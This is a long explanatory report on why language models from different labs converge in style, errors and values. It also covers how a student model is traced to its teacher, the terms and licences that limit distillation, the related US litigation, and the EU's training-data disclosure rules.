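### Why the answers converge

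Models from different labs could give similar answers because of the web text that every lab collects, training that rewards the safest answer, or teacher models that pass on phrases they use often. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find the stage of training at which answers start to converge.

The analysis began with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only a little more so after preference training and reinforcement learning. The prompts that produced the most uniform answers after one stage also did so after the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

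This is evidence against the idea that reward models and judges cause most of the convergence, at least in these models. Teacher models could still be a cause, because most of Tülu 3's fine-tuning answers came from other models.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors, written with Claude's help, demonstrated the format without mentioning the five test topics or their usual images. The resulting model still tended to use particular images for four of the five topics, including a river for time. It can't have learned these from the 30 metaphors, so they probably came from pretraining.

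Next they added one metaphor for each test topic and trained again. If the metaphor used the image that the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. If it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1 to 12%. Absurd images failed completely. For example, after training on the metaphor that time is a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers.

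The result changed when they repeated the absurd metaphor. Five to seven copies were enough to plant it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which seems too strong given this result. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training set, and a teacher that supplies hundreds of thousands of answers will repeat its habits far more than seven times. (The copies did match the test prompt exactly, which real training data rarely would.)

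With a plain prompt, base models' metaphors for time ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. So base models can produce varied metaphors, but writing as an assistant narrows the range.

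This is good evidence that much of the convergence is present before any fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the convergence comes from human writing, because recent base models were also trained on a lot of chatbot text. Fortier and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining included more assistant-like text. A popular model may therefore influence models across the whole industry without any developer choosing it as a reference. Fortier and colleagues did not search the pretraining data for the source of the preferences, and a preliminary check found that how often an image occurs in that data can't by itself predict which image wins.

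Shared objectives may matter more than the results for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 suggest. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and compared them with scores from reward models and judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about them. If a judge consistently scores one of two equally good metaphors higher, reinforcement learning will favour that metaphor every time. Labs that train heavily on judges' scores for creative writing could see a larger effect than Ai2 did, because Ai2's last training stage used rewards that a program could check.

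In the Hivemind data, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to be unusually similar to models from other companies. This fits the explanation based on teachers, since both companies' models appear repeatedly as teachers in published recipes. But a model that writes very average prose would also resemble other companies' models, even if none of them had trained on its output. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by model-written text as possible causes, and leave the question open.

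Most likely, pretraining determines which ideas are available and popular, and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers then strengthens some of them. If the teacher shares the common preference for rivers, very few examples are enough to reinforce it. Introducing something unusual requires consistent examples, which a single teacher provides but a mixture of teachers may not.

### Making the same mistakes

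Shared mistakes are better evidence of likeness than shared correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

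Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The analysis did not include which teacher each model had learned from, so it can't show how much of the similarity comes from shared teachers and how much from shared web data.

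Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Shared web data would hardly produce so much agreement, so an undisclosed relationship seems likely, though the answers don't show what it is.

Later studies have found similar overlaps in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

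*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimation problems, where answers can be wrong by any amount. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. If $n$ estimates all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 estimates and $\rho = 0.59$, that is $30/18.1$, or about 1.7. Models of the same family had no detectably higher correlation than models of different families, so choosing judges from several companies would have helped little.

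Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from the task itself, because two forecasters who both give an event a 60% chance will have the same error whatever happens, even if they reached the number separately. The human figure comes from earlier research on different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

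It is possible to work out how much a second model from another family helps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share of false statements that both accept is

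$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. If each model accepts 20% of false statements (an invented figure), that reduction lowers the share that both accept from $0.04 + 0.36 \times 0.16$, or 9.8%, to $0.04 + 0.26 \times 0.16$, or 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting both error rates to 15% would lower the share to 6.8%. In the actual tests, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and a different way of reading the activations gave a slight increase across families. As with panels of judges, using more accurate models usually reduces shared errors more than using models from different makers.

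Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They tested models on pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share a mistake. The method misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which are the most dangerous cases for anyone relying on a panel of judges.

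Style and mistakes turn out to be related, but in an unexpected way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Write $C(x)$ for the compressed length of answer $x$, and $C(xy)$ for that of both answers joined. The distance is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

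If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is $(700 - 400)/500 = 0.6$. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then subtracted the distance predicted by the answers' length and mix of characters, so the remainder reflected the order and structure of the writing.

The study compared how differently 38 models structured their answers to 100 open-ended prompts with the wrong answers they shared on ten unrelated sets of benchmarks. Models that structured their text more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The association was modest, averaging -0.22 on a scale from -1 to 1. Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once structure was held constant. So two models may still be useful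 checks on each other if they both compare time to a river, but are somewhat riskier if they build their sentences alike. Groups of five models chosen for their structural differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

### Political and moral opinions

A model's opinions are closer to what people usually mean by its values than its metaphors or arithmetic are. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. xAI's Grok averaged about -8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average was not statistically different from zero.

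Earlier tests had similar results. All six models in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) leaned left in every language tested, although the models differed significantly from one another. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), larger models gave more left-leaning and libertarian answers than smaller ones in each model family. Such a consistent effect of size would be odd if shared teachers were the main cause, but larger models may learn their teachers' opinions more accurately.

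An average on a left-right scale can hide disagreements. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on specific disputes. The models agreed on several, but DeepSeek and Mistral supported Russia's claim to the Kuril Islands while the others supported Japan's. Every model except DeepSeek answered that China does not respect minority rights. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave the same answers on every issue.

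The only perfect match was between two generations of OpenAI models, which fits the evidence that traits pass most easily within a lab. It could also mean that OpenAI applied the same policies to both. The split over China fits the experiment in which a Qwen model learned Claude's style but kept Beijing's position on Taiwan. A common source of training text seems to matter less on issues that a developer or its government cares about.

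The models look more uniform on personal values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had ten models choose what to do in everyday scenarios and scored each choice on ten basic values, such as security and conformity. Most pairs of models, including American and Chinese ones, had correlations above 0.85. Gemini was the outlier, with an average correlation of 0.70. The 47 human participants differed from one another much more.

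The contrast with people is partly an effect of averaging. The analysis that compared people and models averaged each model's results over whole categories of scenarios, which smooths out oddities that remain visible in a single person's answers. Models and people also ranked the ten values in broadly the same order, so some of the agreement between labs is agreement with what most people think.

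The same applies to moral verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models' judgements closely matched those of the human majority, with a kappa of about 0.85, but that the models gave different moral grounds for them. If two labs' models both condemn a theft, they haven't necessarily learned anything from each other. Agreement on questions that divide people evenly would be better evidence that they had, because a majority human view couldn't explain it.

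### Tracing a student to its teacher

Comparing whole populations of models can't show which model taught which. Distillation attribution tries to identify a particular student model's teacher by looking for the teacher's characteristic patterns in the student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOUT, the most practical recent method. Outsiders can use it because it needs only text from the student and from a list of possible teachers.

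SCOUT analyzes the grammar of an answer rather than its content. It replaces each word or symbol with its part of speech and counts every sequence of three to five parts of speech. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, for instance, often writes a verb, a pronoun and another verb, as in "Let me start". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b tends to drop subjects and articles, as in "Need third". SCOUT averages these counts over 200 prompts to make a profile of each candidate teacher, and discards the 15% of patterns that distinguish the candidates least.

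It then measures how far each of the student's answers is from each profile. The raw distance can mislead, because a candidate with ordinary grammar will be close to everyone. SCOUT corrects for this by checking how far the other candidates are from the same profile. For candidate $k$ and $N$ prompts, the score is

$$Z_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\delta_{ik} - \mu_{ik}\big),$$

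where $\delta_{ik}$ is the student's distance on prompt $i$, $\mu_{ik}$ is the other candidates' average distance on that prompt, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of their distances. The lowest score wins.

Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.28 from candidate B (all the numbers here are invented). If the other candidates are typically 0.40 from A, with a spread of 0.05, A's score is $-0.10/0.05 = -2$. If they are typically 0.30 from B, with a spread of 0.04, B's score is $-0.02/0.04 = -0.5$. SCOUT selects A, even though the student is closer to B, because the student is unusually close to A and its distance from B is fairly typical.

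Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, and on 12 models that other groups made by training those two further. SCOUT traced all 12 to R1 on each of two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts. It also identified R1 as the source for both of DeepSeek's models, and correctly did not for the two Qwen models from before distillation. A competing method, which requires a copy of the student model from before distillation, did equally well on mathematics but traced at most four of the 12 to R1 on conversation.

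Ten of the 12 kept the teacher's grammar even though they had received only reinforcement learning or similar training since DeepSeek's distillation, with no new answers from R1. Jang and colleagues found the same persistence in 13 other series of published models, with five different teachers. So shared teachers make models' prose more alike, and the effect can last through later training by developers who never chose that teacher.

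In this test SCOUT had to pick one of ten candidates, so its score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show how well it can detect that none of them was the teacher. A separate experiment tested this with 19 small students. When the students had just been fine-tuned on mathematics, SCOUT identified the teacher of 18, and when the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, it did not wrongly identify another model. For students trained on conversation, it identified the teacher of 15 out of 19, again with no false identifications.

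Closely related candidates are much harder to tell apart. Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on seven models trained on R1's answers, and it traced all seven to R1 when the list contained ten fairly distinct candidates. When they added the other six students to the list, it picked R1 only once, because the students' text so closely resembles their teacher's and one another's. The rival method, which uses a copy of the student from before distillation, still traced six of the seven to R1. An auditor with only text to work from may therefore be able to say that a model learned from R1 or one of its relatives, but not which. Successive versions of Claude or GPT could be similarly hard to separate, and the American security agencies' lists of alleged teachers include several versions of each.

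A later teacher can also hide an earlier one. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned students a second time, on 800 answers from a new teacher. After 200 of those answers, SCOUT identified the new teacher in all 36 cases. In a similar experiment, they removed the new teacher from the list to see whether SCOUT could still identify the old one. Early in the second round it did so in all 18 cases, but by the end it did so in only six, no better than guessing. At least for grammar, then, a developer can replace a teacher's influence with little additional training. The experiment did not test opinions, which SCOUT cannot detect because it discards the words.

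When SCOUT abstains, it means only that the student's current writing doesn't point clearly to anyone on the list. The real teacher may be missing from the list or too similar to another candidate, or later training may have covered its traces. No method that reads only a model's answers can fully escape this last problem. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories. The best possible accuracy is

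$$\frac{1+d}{2},$$

where $d$ measures how much the answers differ between the two histories, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If $d$ is 0.1, even a perfect auditor will be right only 55% of the time. A company that SCOUT fails to link to a teacher may still have used it.

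## What terms of service and licences permit

The contract or licence that comes with a model mostly determines whether a developer may use it as a teacher or judge. The big American labs generally let customers own a closed model's answers but forbid them to train competing models on those answers. Several strong open-weight models have no such restriction. The bans may be hard to enforce in court, but a developer that intends to honour its contracts still has to plan around them.

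### Closed models

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover access through its API, the customer "owns its Outputs". But the customer may not use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves, and may not help anyone else to do so. The other main American labs have similar rules:

| Company | Who owns the outputs | What users may not build with them | Exceptions |
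|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer | Competing models or any other competing product | Tools that don't compete, such as classifiers; other uses with written permission |
| OpenAI | The user | Models that compete with OpenAI's | For businesses, classifiers for their own use and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
| Google | Google claims no ownership | Models that compete with its Gemini services | By separate agreement |
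| xAI | The user | Models or services that compete with xAI's | By separate agreement |

Owning the outputs may not mean much. Anthropic assigns customers its rights in them "(if any)", and the copy of OpenAI's terms in Open Casebook has the same qualification, presumably because neither company was sure it had any rights to assign.

Anthropic's ban is wider than OpenAI's or Google's because it covers any competing product. Anthropic sells coding and office tools as well as access to models, so a software company could compete with it without building a chatbot.

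Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use Claude's answers to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarising or search, but not general chatbots or models that write open-ended text. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is hard to reconcile with the permitted uses. The obvious way to build a sentiment classifier is to have Claude label product reviews as positive or negative, then train the classifier to reproduce those labels, which makes them training targets. Anthropic is stricter with consumers, and counts training any machine-learning model as forbidden competition.

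Most of the debate is about models used as teachers, but the same rules apply to models used as judges. A score is an output, so a developer who has Claude grade answers and then trains a rival chatbot on the grades breaks the rule, just as one who copies Claude's prose does. It is less clear whether a developer may use Claude to compare two finished versions of its own chatbot and release the better one. The developer doesn't train on Claude's verdicts, but does use them to help choose what its users get.

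Anthropic gives safety as well as commercial reasons for the ban. It points out that a model trained on Claude's outputs loses Claude's safeguards, and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. These concerns are reasonable, but they would apply equally to non-competing models, some of which Anthropic lets customers train.

Some providers also license distillation. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a tool for training its smaller models on its larger models' answers, and Amazon introduced one for several companies' models, including Claude. In these services the teacher and student come from the same maker, and the student stays on the provider's servers. Hidden traits pass from teacher to student most easily when the two also share a starting model, but makers seldom disclose whether they do. If the models do share one, a customer who follows the rules would be more exposed to this subliminal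 learning than one who breaks them by training an unrelated model on Claude's answers.

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material as long as copies keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also stated that people could distil R1 to train other models.

Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Apache 2.0 licence. People who redistribute a model must include the licence and mark the files they have changed, and they lose the patent rights the licence grants if they sue over patents in the model. The licence puts no conditions on outputs, so OpenAI allows competitors to train on answers from gpt-oss, though it forbids them to train on answers from its closed GPT models.

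Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned the use of outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, in July 2024, and extended Llama 3's naming rule, which had covered models built with Llama itself, to models trained on its outputs. Anyone who distributes a model they trained with Llama or its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name and display "Built with Llama". A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a version of Llama needs a separate licence for that version, which Meta can refuse.

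Ai2's Llama-3.1-Tulu-3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron follow Meta's rule that the names of models built with Llama must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek put the word near the end in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Meta is not known to have objected.

The naming rule is unusual because it lets the public identify a reference model. Users of Llama-Nemotron can see from its name that it started from Llama, but the name doesn't mention its other main teacher, R1, because the MIT licence doesn't require it. A student trained only on a teacher's text contains no copy of the teacher's parameters, so under the MIT and Apache licences its developer doesn't have to credit the teacher's maker.

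### Who owns an answer

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Indiana Law Journal, 2025), Henderson and Lemley argue that most restrictions in AI companies' terms of use have a weak legal basis. Their main argument is that the companies are trying to license things they probably don't own.

American copyright protects works by human authors, and Claude's answer to a question has no human author. The case for copyright in the model's weights (its parameters) isn't much stronger. An automatic training process sets them, and a court could see them as a purely functional method for turning inputs into outputs, which copyright doesn't cover.

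Variant's *License to Distill* considers a third possibility, that a lab holds copyright in its selection of training data. Variant is a venture capital firm that regards distillation as a check on the largest labs, so it has an interest in concluding that distillation is legal. But its reasoning here is persuasive. Copyright in a collection protects the creative choice and arrangement of material. Taking nearly everything on the web involves little creative choice, and a model's answers don't reveal what the lab selected.

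Even if a lab did have a copyright, a distiller could argue fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying for new purposes. The lab's best precedent would be *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The startup Ross had copied short summaries of legal points from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool, and the court rejected its fair-use defence. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* instead compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a company studies how a program behaves without access to its code. Courts have often tolerated reverse engineering because copyright protects expression rather than methods.

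If weights have no copyright, open-weight licences are also in doubt. Henderson and Lemley think an open-source licence is then "relatively meaningless". This matters little for DeepSeek's MIT licence, because developers would not need the permission it grants. It matters more for Meta, which would have to rely on contract law alone to enforce its naming rule and its limit on large companies.

### What remains of the contract

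A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a user can post a model's answers online, where a competitor who never accepted the terms can collect and train on them. Copyright would bind the competitor too, but the labs probably don't hold copyright in the answers. According to Variant, many businesses now resell outputs. A lab may have a good claim against the reseller, but to hold the buyer liable it would have to show that the two acted together.

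Federal law may override the contract even between the lab and its own customer. Contract law is state law, and the US Copyright Act stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of work that copyright covers. The lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying lyrics from its pages. Genius didn't own the songs, so it relied on its terms of service, which banned copying. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that this was really a copyright claim and that Genius could not bring it under state law.

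Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago enforced a contract's ban on commercial use of telephone listings from a CD-ROM, even though copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who accept it, whereas copyright applies to everyone. A lab's chances of enforcing its terms therefore depend on where it sues.

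The labs' position is more like Genius's, since they are trying to restrict the copying of text whose copyright they don't own. Variant mentions two more weaknesses in Anthropic's case. Everyone who wants to use Claude must accept the same standard terms, so the ban starts to look like a right against everyone. Anthropic has also given the outputs to the customer, so it can restrict them only through the contract.

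Courts are more likely to uphold rules about access, because these deal with conduct such as lying about one's identity or sharing a password. But the lab still has to prove that the breach caused it a loss. When the social network X sued Bright Data for collecting posts in breach of its terms, the court accepted that the terms bound Bright Data. But it dismissed the contract claim because X had described only losses from the copying and sale of the posts, which the court considered a matter for copyright law.

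Anthropic's terms also limit the damages it could win. They exclude lost profits and cap all other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a startup spent $3 million on Claude in a year and used the answers to build a rival product that would otherwise have cost $50 million, Anthropic could recover at most $3 million for the breach of contract alone. The cap would probably not protect a customer who committed fraud, because California law, which governs most of these contracts, doesn't let people contract out of responsibility for fraud. Anthropic has also kept the right to ask a court to order the customer to stop, which could be worth far more than the damages. It is an open question whether a court would order a company to delete a student model it had already trained.

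### How the distiller got in

A lab has better claims against someone who obtained the answers by deception. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation. The US Supreme Court has held that merely misusing access one was given does not break this law, so an ordinary customer who trains a model on Claude's answers probably doesn't break it. But according to Variant, courts have accepted that someone can be liable if they return through fake accounts after a company has revoked their access.

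The company must then prove at least $5,000 in losses. That would be a trivial sum for Anthropic, but courts disagree about which losses count. Some accept the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defences, while others want evidence of harm to the computers themselves. A distiller's paid requests do not harm a lab's servers, since the lab sells the service of answering them.

Trade-secret law similarly generally allows people to take apart a product they acquired fairly, but not to obtain a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. Using thousands of fraudulent accounts might well count as improper means, and at least one appeals court has held that using bots to gather data on a scale no person could manage can also be improper. Identifying the secret is harder, because a lab's secrets are its weights, design and training methods, and a distiller sees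 none of these. The lab would have to persuade a court that millions of answers amount to the secrets behind them, and Variant reports that no court has accepted this.

Competition law could work against the labs. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but if it sells to everyone on condition that no buyer uses the product to compete, that is an agreement, and American courts examine such agreements more closely than refusals. Henderson and Lemley call such clauses "noxious as a matter of public policy" and expect them to do worse in court than clauses against harmful uses.

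A distiller would still have to prove that the restriction harms competition in the market as a whole, which is difficult when several labs sell similar models. All the main American labs impose this restriction, so a developer can't avoid it by switching between them. That makes the combined effect much greater, but American law does not normally treat similar terms as a conspiracy if each company adopted them independently.

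### No known test case

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, model makers had only suspended some accounts, and none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. That still seems to be true in early December 2026. No lab is known to have sued anyone for distilling its model, despite the accusations of mass copying that began in February.

The public may not know about every dispute over distillation. Anthropic requires customers to attempt an informal settlement for 45 days and then go to private arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin, depending on where the customer is. A company could win or lose a distillation case in arbitration without setting a legal precedent.

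Henderson and Lemley infer from the lack of lawsuits that the labs' legal position is weak, since companies of this size can afford lawyers. This is plausible, but the labs may also have held back because the companies accused most often are in China. Variant thinks Anthropic would have a strong claim against the Chinese labs because of the fake accounts, but could rarely collect on a judgment.

Elon Musk's company xAI is a more revealing case because an American court could easily reach it. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of other outlets' reports, reports an allegation that xAI spent months training coding models on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut off xAI's API access in January 2026, but xAI's engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and intermediary services. Musk had already acknowledged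 in court that xAI partly used OpenAI's technology to train its Grok models, and called this industry practice.

If these reports are accurate, Anthropic could have taken xAI to court and had evidence that it had revoked access, but it isn't known to have sued. It may have had commercial reasons not to, since the same article reports that Anthropic rents computing capacity that xAI doesn't need. A lawsuit could also let xAI's lawyers demand records of how Anthropic trained Claude.

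In a related case that is still under way, the legal research company Fastcase sued the AI company Alexi in November 2025 for using its licensed database to train and run a commercial AI product, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. A ruling could show how judges interpret contractual limits on AI training. But Fastcase supplied an extensively tagged database to a particular customer under a 2021 licence, so even a clear win for Fastcase would offer only modest support for standard terms that cover a chatbot's answers.

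### Fair use for books, condemnation for distillation

The labs that forbid others to train on their models' answers also defend their right to train on other people's writing without permission. In September 2026 the US government sided with the labs in both disputes within about a week.

The US Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September in the copyright cases that the New York Times and others have brought against OpenAI. The department called training on written works "exceedingly transformative" because the model learns patterns from the text and the copying serves a different purpose from the original. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that such a brief is only advisory and that this appears to be the government's first in the many lawsuits over AI training.

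The department illustrated its argument with the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argued that it would be absurd if Didion had owed Hemingway money every time she published something. A new work that competes with an old one without reproducing its expression does not cause the kind of harm that copyright law recognises. The department also warned that compulsory licensing would leave the market to the few technology companies that could afford the fees.

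The following week, three US security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the government is taking incompatible positions.

The labs answer that they object to how the copiers behaved. Anthropic accepts distillation in general but objects to competitors who use fraudulent accounts, break its terms and evade its ban on users in China. OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek in February, and it has also defended fair use. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists an October blog post titled "Fair use benefits everyone".

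This is a good answer as far as fake accounts are concerned. Fair use is a defence against copyright claims and doesn't excuse fraud. The US Department of Justice treated how a developer acquires works as a separate question from training on them, and took a position only on training. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also separated the two. The judge accepted that training on books was fair use, but Anthropic still paid to settle claims that it had used pirated copies. Someone who thinks that anyone may learn from what they lawfully obtain can consistently object to both pirated books and fake accounts.

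But this principle doesn't support banning honest customers from training on a model's answers. A developer who pays for Claude's answers and trains on them is doing roughly what Didion did with Hemingway's stories. The department's worry about fees also applies to teacher models, because requiring developers to get a leading lab's permission to learn from its model protects the companies already ahead.

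The labs can reply that customers accept the ban on training when they sign up, whereas Hemingway's readers made no such agreement about writing fiction. But websites have terms of service too, and Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts in breach of its user agreement. According to Variant, Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court, where it could have used defences such as fair use. In March 2026 the federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Anthropic can still defend its own contract, but it would have to explain why its ban on training deserves more respect than Reddit's ban on scraping.

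A student model can directly replace its teacher, as Ross's tool could have replaced Westlaw, whereas it is debatable how often a chatbot replaces a newspaper. In the Justice Department's view, however, competition counts only if the new work reproduces protected expression. If the courts adopt that view, it will be easier for OpenAI to defend its training on news articles and harder for any lab to bring a copyright claim against a distiller.

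### Which teachers this leaves

The terms affect the largest labs least because these labs can use their own models. A lab that trains a small model on its best large one needs nobody's permission, and no other company sees the data. The terms therefore favour companies that already have a strong model, and they add to the technical reasons why traits pass from one generation of a lab's models to the next.

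A company can probably use Claude within the rules if it wants a narrow tool, such as a classifier for customer complaints, or is content to fine-tune a lab's smaller model on the lab's servers. A large firm may also be able to negotiate its own licence. Variant expects the labs to prefer such deals and to limit public access to their newest models, because courts are more willing to enforce a negotiated contract than standard terms. The lab could also require the firm to impose the same limits on its own customers.

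A startup or non-profit that wants to build a general assistant has fewer options. If it respects the terms and can't negotiate an exception, it has to use an open-weight teacher. It could choose gpt-oss, but many of the best models with permissive licences are Chinese. That may be partly why Ai2 used Qwen3 as a teacher and Nvidia used R1, though both models were also strong candidates on quality. Variant gives a more recent example, in which the American company Thinking Machines distilled open Chinese models for the model Inkling.

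Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese labs to use Claude at all, but it has little hope of enforcing a judgment against them. A lab willing to use false accounts risks little beyond losing them. If the accusations are right, the terms have stopped cautious American developers from training their models on Claude's outputs but have not stopped some of their Chinese competitors.

American developers may train their models on Claude indirectly. Suppose a Chinese lab trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers and an American startup distils that model. The startup has never had a contract with Anthropic covering those answers and probably has no obligations to it. The startup's model may pick up some of Claude's habits, but the Chinese lab has decided which of them to keep. The model could write like Claude and still give Beijing's position on Taiwan, as the Qwen model trained on Claude's answers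 did.

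## Governance options and what each would change

A startup that trains its model to resemble another may never find out that the other model was itself trained to resemble Claude. Some policy proposals would make these training histories public, or give more people a say over which reference models exist and what values they have. Others would stop foreign companies from copying American models, and these have much more support in Washington.

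### Disclosing teachers and judges

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they give the models away. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the official form. In its section on synthetic data, providers must declare whether they trained on another AI model's outputs and name that model if it is on the market. This covers distillation and "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", so it applies to models used as judges as well as teachers. Providers that modified an existing model must name that model too.

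Disclosing only the models' names can leave out the most important information. A company that asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers would have to name Claude but not describe the request. Models that only clean or enrich data are exempt, and a provider might argue that this exemption covers a judge model that filtered a teacher model's answers.

Public datasets are a bigger gap. Providers report these in a different part of the form, where they have to name only "large" datasets, those that exceed 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens. UltraFeedback's 256,000 rated answers would total about 0.26 billion tokens, even at 1,000 tokens each. A developer could therefore train on GPT-4's ratings without mentioning GPT-4, as long as it gave a general description of its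 smaller datasets.

The rule also leaves out many student models. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model counts as a provider only if the change is substantial, and the Commission's guidelines usually set that threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on a few hundred thousand of a teacher model's answers takes far less than that.

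Disclosure would tell users, companies that build on the model, and the teacher's maker which teacher a developer had copied, but it would not stop the developer from choosing any particular teacher. The European Commission lists informing the teacher's maker among the benefits. However, a developer who broke Anthropic's terms would have to either admit it in a public summary or lie, so the summaries are likely to be least reliable about the most disputed teachers.

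The form seems easy to fill in. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five documents they found in January 2026. Three scored 100% for transparency on synthetic data. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 60%, partly because it listed models in the wrong box. A Microsoft document for Phi-4, which the company had not labelled as an official summary, scored 9%. The researchers found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

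At that time the EU could not yet punish anyone, because enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

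### Auditing where a model came from

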